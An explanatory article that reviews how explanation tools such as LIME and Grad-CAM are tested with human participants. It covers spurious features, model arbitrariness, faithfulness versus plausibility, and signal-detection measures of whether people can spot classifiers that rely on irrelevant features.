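# How explanations help people judge whether a model's reasoning is sensible or arbitrary, and how such explanations are tested

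## What makes a model's reasons sensible or arbitrary

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that builds tools to show people why a model produced a particular output. One of the main hopes for these tools is that they will help people notice when a model gives right answers for bad reasons, as when it labels an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it. Since 2016, researchers have tested this hope in experiments with human participants. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on whether explanations help and found it mixed. Understanding these experiments requires some vocabulary, starting with what counts as a bad reason.

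### What a test score leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "fracture" or "no fracture" and emails into "spam" or "not spam". Developers give a training procedure thousands of examples, each labelled with the right answer. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The developers also keep some labelled examples out of training, and the share of these that the finished model gets right is called its held-out accuracy.

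A high score on held-out examples shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a model can score well by relying on quirks of that source. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation tool LIME, describes a classifier that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right, but the words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, but the word would not help classify text from other sources.

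*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as an input feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the task. The paper's example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears mostly on children's X-rays, a model can use it to predict age.

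Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks reached 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knee X-rays presumably don't show either habit directly. But a network can also tell, with over 95% accuracy, which clinical centre took an X-ray in the same collection, and patients differ from centre to centre. One plausible explanation is that the networks picked up signs of the centre and used them to predict what its patients avoid.

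### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Ribeiro and colleagues call their newsgroup classifier's reasons arbitrary, and most people would agree. But "arbitrary" can mean at least three different complaints, and an explanation can help with some much more than others.

The complaint about the newsgroup classifier is that it bases its predictions on something irrelevant. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives a similar example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach always applies this rule, it is arbitrary because sneaker colour doesn't help win the meet.

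A decision can also be an accident of training. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, fitted 100 simple models to different random subsamples of COMPAS, a US dataset on criminal reoffending. For one person in the test set, all 100 models predicted reoffending. For another, they split down the middle, so that this person's prediction depended on which model someone happened to deploy. Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given case. If B models split into B₀ votes for one answer and B₁ for the other, the estimate is

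SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1)).

With 100 models, a unanimous vote gives an agreement score of 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.82, and an even split gives just under 0.5. Across 101 random forests (models that pool the votes of many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5.

Medical imaging has the same problem. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of their networks, which differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, only two had a statistically significant difference in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet the copies disagreed on some cases in every dataset, from 1.2% of blood cell images with one type of network to 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.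 A case counts as a disagreement if even one of the 50 copies dissents, so the 50% figure does not mean that the copies were evenly split on half the ultrasounds. The amount of disagreement varies a lot. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that similarly accurate models of reoffending can agree about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case.

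A prediction can rest on an irrelevant feature or depend on an accident of training, and either fault can occur without the other. If a hospital tag appears on every child's X-ray, 100 retrained copies of a model will probably all learn to use it and make the same predictions. But a borderline patient's prediction may change from copy to copy even though every copy uses clinically relevant features. An explanation of one copy's prediction cannot reveal this variation because it contains no information about the other 99.

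Finally, an output may have no stable relation to the input, like the verdict of a judge who tosses a coin. This problem applies to programs that use chance when they run, most obviously language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. It rarely applies to ordinary classifiers, which, once trained, always give the same output for the same input. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites Cooper, Frankle and De Sa's argument that non-deterministic machine learning code differs from ordinary rules because one program produces a whole distribution of outcomes.

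Nearly all user studies of explanations test only whether people notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Research on accidents of training has mostly not involved human participants, and the studies that did had a different purpose. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions in which reviewers saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. It tested whether this random choice affected the admission decision, and did not involve explanations. From here on, "arbitrary model" therefore means a model that relies on something irrelevant to its task.

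### Strange is not the same as arbitrary

A reason can look strange to people without being arbitrary, as an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier change its answer. Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture in an ordinary training set a new label at random, then altered it imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships and ships as frogs. They then trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing.

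The classifier could hardly have learned that from anything visible in the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and stop being predictive after tiny changes to the image. They add that as long as models rely on such features, people cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to them and true to the model.

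Whether these should be called features is disputed. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects them to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", and it is hard to explain why only "green" is safe to use for predictions about the future. In Buckner's account, some inscrutable features may be real properties that only machines can detect, while others may be artifacts, like a lens flare, which can help prediction even though it isn't part of the object photographed.

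Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They tested robust and non-robust features under the usual training with labels and three other ways of training, and compared performance on the features alone with performance on whole images. In the worst of the four settings on CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept 0.307 of whole-image performance and robust features kept 0.791.

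In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that there was still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation to the one based on non-robust features, arguing that training against adversarial examples makes a network drop those features and so leaves it fewer to represent.

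None of this has to be settled to see the problem for a user. Snow is perfectly intelligible and a bad reason to call something a wolf. A pixel pattern that nobody can see may be a decent reason. What matters is whether the link between feature and label will hold where the model goes to work, and looking odd or looking familiar is poor evidence either way. (The 63.3% doesn't establish it either, since the test pictures came from the same source as the originals.)

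### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A post hoc explanation accounts for a model's prediction after the model has made it. A separate method produces the explanation because people cannot understand the model by reading it. The most common kind is the feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) contributed to the prediction. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as highlighted regions.

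Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output; some papers call it "correctness" or "fidelity". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers confuse the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

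It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful to how it made its prediction. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can be attached to a classifier. It will produce fluent, human-sounding reasons, with no guarantee that the classifier used any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with reasons of this sort and believes they are the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge.

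Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers can instead test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the words with the highest scores to see whether the prediction changes, but every such test relies on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

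Usefulness is a third property, and only two of the three usual levels of evaluation measure it with people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights never reflected what the model did. Better decisions are valuable, but they don't show that an explanation is faithful.

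### The inference a user makes

What, then, does somebody do who looks at a few explanations and decides that a model is fine? The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The explanations are faithful.
2. The cases shown are representative of the cases the model will meet.
3. The user knows which features are relevant to the task.
4. The explanations point to relevant features.
5. Therefore, the model is sensible.

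The user can see only the fourth line. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about the other three, each of which can fail. They argue for explanations that are "faithful and intelligible", propose showing several representative predictions, and rely on people's prior knowledge of the subject.

The first premise fails when the explanation identifies something the model did not use or omits something it did. Adebayo and colleagues ran attribution methods on normal models, which did not depend on the hospital tag, and found that the maps tended to highlight the tag anyway. Sometimes the format of the explanation cannot express the model's reason. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls sepia-toned images "retro", which highlighted patches cannot explain because the tone covers the whole image. Baer and colleagues note that users receive explanations whose correctness they cannot verify.

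The second premise fails when the fault shows only in cases the user never sees. A model that depends on a hospital tag may behave normally on X-rays without one. When Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations on tag-free images, the attribution methods did not reliably reveal which models were defective. The user would have to choose images with the tag, and would only know to do that if they already suspected it.

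A patient's ID number is easy to recognize as a spurious signal. A slight blur in the background or the type of scanner is harder to judge, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that ruling a signal spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues are harder still, because people can't see these patterns and so have no expertise in them.

Even a faithful explanation that points to relevant evidence doesn't quite establish that a model's reasoning is sensible. A saliency map that highlights the right part of a knee image shows where the model's evidence was, but not how the model used it. Explanations also support distrust more strongly than trust. One faithful explanation showing that the model relied on a hospital tag is a good reason to distrust it, but however many reassuring explanations people see, the model may still rely on a tag in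 the next case.

### Hits and false alarms

Someone who distrusts every model will catch all the arbitrary ones, so a good test must also penalize distrust of sensible models. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, provides a way to do this. If the signal is an arbitrary model, then distrusting an arbitrary model is a hit and distrusting a sensible one is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which applies the theory to explanations of recommendations, defines the two rates in the standard way, as hits divided by the number of signal trials and false alarms divided by the number of noise trials.

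*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of overseers who accept or reject recommendations, describes two quantities that a single score mixes up but these rates can separate. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting a recommendation. d′ is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on the standard normal curve: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell flawed recommendations from sound ones.

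Suppose a study shows each participant 50 sensible and 50 arbitrary models, with explanations, and asks which models they distrust. Three invented participants might answer as follows.

| Participant | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Right judgements (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts almost everything | 48 | 47 | 51 | 0.20 |
| Trusts almost everything | 3 | 2 | 51 | 0.20 |
| Tells many of them apart | 40 | 10 | 80 | 1.68 |

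On the arbitrary models alone, the participant who distrusts almost everything scores 96%, while the one who can tell sensible models from arbitrary ones scores 80%. The higher scorer has learned almost nothing from the explanations, so a study with only arbitrary models would rank the two participants in the wrong order.

Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. Suppose participants without explanations distrust 25 of the 50 arbitrary models, and participants with explanations distrust 40. If distrust of the sensible models also rose from 25 to 40, d′ is zero in both groups, and the explanations made people more distrustful but no better at telling arbitrary models from sensible ones.

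An even split between sensible and arbitrary models also makes people's warnings more reliable than they are likely to be in most workplaces, where arbitrary models are probably rarer. If only 5 models in 100 were arbitrary, the best participant in the table, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, would catch 4 of the 5 and wrongly distrust 19 of the other 95. More than four in five of the warnings would be false.

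## The wolf and husky experiment and LIME's other user studies

The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them comes from the same paper as the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues used both to test LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier, because it only sends inputs to the classifier and records the outputs. Its explanations are local in that they describe how the classifier behaves around one input, which may differ from how it behaves elsewhere.

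### How LIME explains a prediction

Suppose a classifier has labelled a message "atheism" and someone wants to know why. LIME goes through five steps.

1. It splits the input into components that a person can recognise. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the input and deletes a random selection of components from each. (A deleted superpixel turns grey.)
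3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple formula to the outputs, using only a few components. The numbers in this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, x is the original input and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question. A copy with deletions has two forms: z is the text or picture that the classifier receives, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which components are still there. The explanation is a simpler model g, which LIME chooses from a family G of readable models by solving

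ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here ξ(x) is the resulting explanation, and "argmin" means the g that makes the bracket as small as possible. L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, g(z′) = w·z′, which add up a weight from the list w for every component that is present. They set Ω to zero if g uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation. The loss is

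L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the copies. Each term is the squared gap between the classifier's output and the formula's, multiplied by the copy's proximity weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how fast a copy's influence fades with distance.

Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. It then fits the weights of those K components by least squares. In 2016, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes per picture for Google's Inception image network.

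A document containing only the words "Posting", "faith" and "reason" is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the classifier returns a 0.9 probability of atheism if "Posting" is present and 0.2 otherwise. There are eight possible copies of the document. To keep the arithmetic easy, D is the share of words deleted and σ is 0.5.

| Words kept | Classifier's output | Proximity weight |
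|---|---|---|
| Posting, faith, reason | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Posting, faith | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Posting, reason | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| faith, reason | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Posting | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| faith | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| reason | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| none | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The formula needs an intercept b, a constant added whatever words are present, so g(z′) = b + w₁·Posting + w₂·faith + w₃·reason. To fit the last row exactly, b must be 0.2. To fit the "Posting" row, w₁ must then be 0.7, and to fit the "faith" and "reason" rows, w₂ and w₃ must be zero. These values also fit the other four rows exactly, so the loss is zero whatever the proximity weights are. The explanation is that "Posting" adds 0.7 to the probability and the other words add nothing, which is exactly how the classifier works.

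Leaving out the intercept changes the weights. The linear formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print has none, and without one the best fit to this table gives about 0.79 to "Posting" and 0.09 to each of the other two words. Those two words get some weight because the formula has no other way to account for the classifier's baseline output of 0.2.

LIME deletes several words at once because deleting them one by one can miss words that matter. Suppose the classifier returned 0.9 if either "Posting" or "Host" was present. Deleting only one of them would change nothing, so neither word would seem to matter. Some of LIME's random copies lack both words, and the classifier's score drops on those copies. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem in a rival "greedy" method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes. They tested both methods on simple classifiers that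 used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words each method should find. LIME recovered over 90% of those words, while the greedy method did badly on decision trees.

That is good evidence of faithfulness for small, readable classifiers, but weaker evidence for the large ones that people need LIME for, because nobody has the list of right answers for those. A linear formula can also fail if the classifier's behaviour is very uneven even close to the input, though the size of the remaining errors gives some warning of this. Since the copies are random, a second run can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust" to this noise. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) showed that LIME's explanations vary with the random sampling and with how close the copies are to the original, a setting that somebody has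 to choose.

### Choosing which predictions to show

Each explanation covers one prediction, so a user who wants to judge the whole model has to look at several, but few people will look at hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore limit the user to B explanations and choose which predictions to explain with a procedure they call submodular pick.

LIME first explains all n available cases. The results go into a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each component, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of component j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. For text, each component then gets an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that a word which explains many predictions counts for more. The value of showing a set V of cases is its coverage:

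c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[some case i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0] · Iⱼ.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if component j appears in at least one chosen explanation and 0 otherwise, so showing "Posting" a second time adds nothing.

For example, three documents might have explanations of two words each, all with weight 1. The first has "Posting" and "Host", the second "Posting" and "Re", and the third "God" and "Bible". "Posting" has importance √2, or about 1.41, and every other word has importance 1. If the procedure can pick two documents, it can start with the first, which covers a total importance of 2.41. The second document would then add only 1, because "Posting" is already covered, while the third would add 2, so the procedure picks the third.

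Finding the best set is computationally hard in general. But coverage is submodular, meaning that a case adds less the more cases are already in the set. Repeatedly adding the case that increases coverage most therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Submodular pick only partly addresses the risk that users see unrepresentative cases. It cannot help if no available case contains the hospital tag. If only a few do, the tag will have low importance, and the method may fill the user's limited set of cases with common, harmless features first. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to apply the procedure to images, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

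### Two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that their newsgroup classifier made its predictions for "quite arbitrary reasons". To measure how much this hurt its performance, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, none of them from the newsgroups. They also trained a second classifier of the same type on newsgroup data from which they had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other sources.

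| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned rather little about religion. Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would still have picked it, because the held-out posts shared the "Posting" quirk. LIME's inventors report in O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* that the word appeared in almost 20% of the held-out posts but only twice in the Christianity class.

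One study tested whether ordinary people could use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker looked at six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The study had four settings, with 100 workers in each.

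| Source of explanations | Correct choices, cases picked at random | Correct choices, cases from submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy method | 68% | 75% |
| LIME | 80% | 89% |

A strength of this design is that general suspicion can't raise the score, because a worker who distrusts everything still has to choose one of the two classifiers and will be right half the time. LIME's lead over the greedy method is fairly well supported when both use submodular pick. With 100 workers per setting, a rough 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from 4 to 24 points. The benefit of submodular pick is less certain than Ribeiro and colleagues suggest when they write that it "greatly improves" people's choices. With LIME, it adds nine points, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −1 to 19.

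All four groups saw explanations, though. In *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides about this work, Singh compares the 89% with guessing. A more informative comparison would be with a group that saw only the documents and predictions, or one that saw meaningless highlights, as in a later study that used random explanations when people chose between models. Some indirect evidence suggests that the documents alone would not have been enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem.

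A larger problem is that all 400 workers judged the same pair of classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about other pairs. The difference between these two was also easy to see. The researchers had cleaned one classifier by removing features that would not generalise, and workers could succeed by preferring the classifier whose words looked more related to religion. That rule doesn't help when good and bad features both look plausible or both look strange. Choosing the better of two models also doesn't show whether it is good enough, and the cleaned classifier still got nearly a third of the web pages wrong.

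In the next experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten documents with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then examined each of these ten classifiers, which led to 50 new classifiers, and a third round produced 250. With submodular pick, the three rounds removed about 200 words on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 74%.

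Three non-experts who spent 3.6 minutes each and never saw the web pages could thus produce a better classifier than the researchers' own cleaning had. This is arguably the most persuasive of LIME's user studies, because the score is lower if workers leave in irrelevant words or delete useful ones. A worker who deleted "God" and "Bible" along with "Posting" would probably have made the classifier worse. However, the experiment had no comparison group that marked words in a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary. People may only need a reason to look at the word "Posting", not an explanation, to see that it has nothing to do with religion.

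### The wolf and the husky

For the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a model whose reasoning was arbitrary. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

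The participants were 27 graduate students who knew machine learning (one version of the paper also mentions professors), since the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, for photographs of five wolves and five huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in the snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the participants whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The participants then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

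| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is unlikely to be due to chance. The published totals don't show how many people changed their answers in each direction, but in the least favourable case, 15 people started mentioning snow and two stopped. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker. If seven people lost trust and nobody gained it, the corresponding probability is 1.6%. If all ten people who had trusted the model stopped and three others started, it is 9%.

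It is harder to tell whether the explanations made people better judges, because the experiment didn't include a sensible model. The number of people who distrusted the bad model rose from 17 to 24, and each of them counts as a hit, but nobody could raise a false alarm by distrusting a sensible one. If the same people had also seen a decent classifier, with patches of fur and background highlighted, they might have distrusted it more too. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d′, which measures how well they could tell the two models apart.

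The answers about snow are better evidence than the answers about trust, since general suspicion would not lead anyone to name the right feature. But they also need a comparison, because participants would probably have mentioned snow even if an unfaithful explanation had highlighted it for a classifier that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing happen with the hospital tag.

The experiment also had no control group, and the same people answered the same questions twice. Someone who hears a question again after seeing new material may well infer that the answer should change. Participants also had more time with the photographs, which contained a strong clue. The classifier's two mistakes were the only husky in the snow and the only wolf without it, so anyone who sorted the ten pictures by background would have found that snow matched its answer every time. Twelve people had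 already thought of snow before seeing the explanations, although all of them had other guesses too. A second group that looked at the pictures again without explanations would have shown how many of the remaining 15 needed the explanations to think of snow.

At least 13 of those 15 mentioned snow afterwards, and a second look alone seems unlikely to have changed that many answers. So the explanations probably did show people what this classifier was using. But the conditions were very favourable. Snow is visible, covers a large area and has a name, and the participants knew that classifiers can rely on backgrounds. Later studies used planted shortcuts that users were not told about, some of them much harder to see. Recognising the feature also didn't always lead people to distrust the model. After the explanations, 25 people mentioned snow and three still trusted the model, so at least one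 person did both.

According to the paper, the researchers trained a bad classifier intentionally. They knew its fault in advance and selected test pictures that exposed it, whereas a user with a new model has neither advantage. Retellings can make the fault sound like a discovery. UCI, where Singh was teaching, reported on a talk in which he described a classifier that a student had made in a few hours and that "seemed to work" at first. In his slides, Singh introduces it with the words "Only 1 mistake!".

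Ribeiro and colleagues did penalise false alarms in another experiment, but its users were simulated. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user distrusted a prediction if dropping the marked words in the explanation changed the answer from LIME's formula. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines two rates: how many of the predictions the user trusted deserved it, and how many of the deserving predictions the user trusted. Both too much and too little suspicion lower F1. LIME's F1 was between 91.8% and 96.7% across four kinds of classifier and two sets of product reviews. This supports the faithfulness of the explanations, but it doesn't show whether people can use them as well, because the simulated user knew exactly which words were bad and applied that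 knowledge without error.

### Judging two image networks with Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, modelled their own test of trust on LIME's and ran it with images. Grad-CAM draws saliency maps for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the inside of the network. Such a network passes a picture through layers of filters, and each filter k in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid Aᵏ that records where in the picture it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each filter supports a class, then adds up the grids accordingly:

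αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ).

Here y is the network's score for the class, Z is the number of cells in a grid, and the derivative ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score changes with the cell in row i and column j. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that count against the class. The result is blurry, often only 14 cells across, so the researchers also multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that shows fine detail but often produces nearly the same image for every class. They call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

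In their first human study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers which of the two a map depicted. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so 61.23% is a modest success. Deconvolution, another older method, reached 53.33%, and the researchers remark that it did better than Guided Backpropagation despite being less pleasing to look at.

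The trust study compared two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision (a standard score for this task, out of 100) of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so the predictions gave no hint about which network was better. For each picture, 54 workers saw one map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable), with 0 meaning equal. The average rating was 1.00 when the maps were made with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 when they were made with Guided Grad-CAM.

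A general suspicion of models would not affect the result of this test, just as it would not affect the choice between newsgroup classifiers. The test also has a baseline, since workers who saw two identical predictions and no maps should average about zero. The maps evidently carried some information about which network was better. But Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, even though its maps had left workers unable to tell which object they were looking at. If people could not see what a map was evidence for, they could hardly have judged whether the evidence was sensible. They may have been responding to something simpler, such as how clean the map looked. VGG-16 may produce cleaner maps than AlexNet, and a test with only one pair of networks cannot separate the effect of cleanliness from that of reliability.

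AlexNet was also a weaker network, but nothing in the study indicates that it was arbitrary in the sense of relying on irrelevant features. A network that relied on snow could be highly accurate and produce a crisp map of the snow, and people who prefer crisp maps would then favour the wrong model.

Selvaraju and colleagues, who built Grad-CAM, used it themselves to find one model with arbitrary reasoning, but this was not a user study. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and it got 82% right on a more balanced test set. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, keeping the total the same, accuracy rose to 90%. This single case is closer to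 real use than the wolf classifier, because nobody chose the pictures to create the fault.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which refined Grad-CAM, uses "trust" for yet another measurement. Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field looked at pairs of maps for 250 images, one from each method, and picked the map that best described the object. The new method scored 109.69 to the old one's 56.08, which the paper presents as evidence of greater trust in the model. But the votes measured the maps' plausibility, because both maps in each pair came from the same VGG-16 network, and participants had no second model to compare it with and never had to decide whether to trust it.

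## The 2017 call for rigorous evaluation and its uptake

The LIME and Grad-CAM teams each invented their own tests of trust, so their results are hard to compare. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a common scheme that sorts such tests by who takes part and how closely the task resembles real work. Researchers still use it.

### When anyone needs an explanation

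Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation. Either their mistakes do little harm, or people have studied the problem and used the system long enough to trust it despite its flaws. Explanations become necessary when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that developers cannot write down everything they want from the system and so cannot train or test for it. For example, no one can list every situation a self-driving car will meet, and a lender may want fair decisions but have no formula for fairness. Developers may also design a clinical system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

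Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but when part of the goal is missing from the specification, nobody knows how large the resulting error is.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a medical case first reported by Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

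This argument is also a reason to be wary of computed scores for explanations. If people need explanations to catch problems that nobody managed to express in a formula, a formula for the quality of explanations may well leave something out too.

### "You'll know it when you see it"

In 2017, researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a list of rules or a linear model with few features, and then built better models of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that both approaches largely rely on "you'll know it when you see it". They don't dismiss this, since humans are the right judges of what humans can understand. But it doesn't settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, whether a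 model with few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, or whether a doctor at a bedside needs the same explanation as a scientist with days to spare.

Lipton complains that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. The term can mean that a person could work through the whole model by hand, that each part of the model makes sense by itself, or that the training procedure is well understood. Post hoc explanations may provide none of these and still be informative.

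A model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of features by hand, though people often call linear models interpretable and deep networks opaque. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

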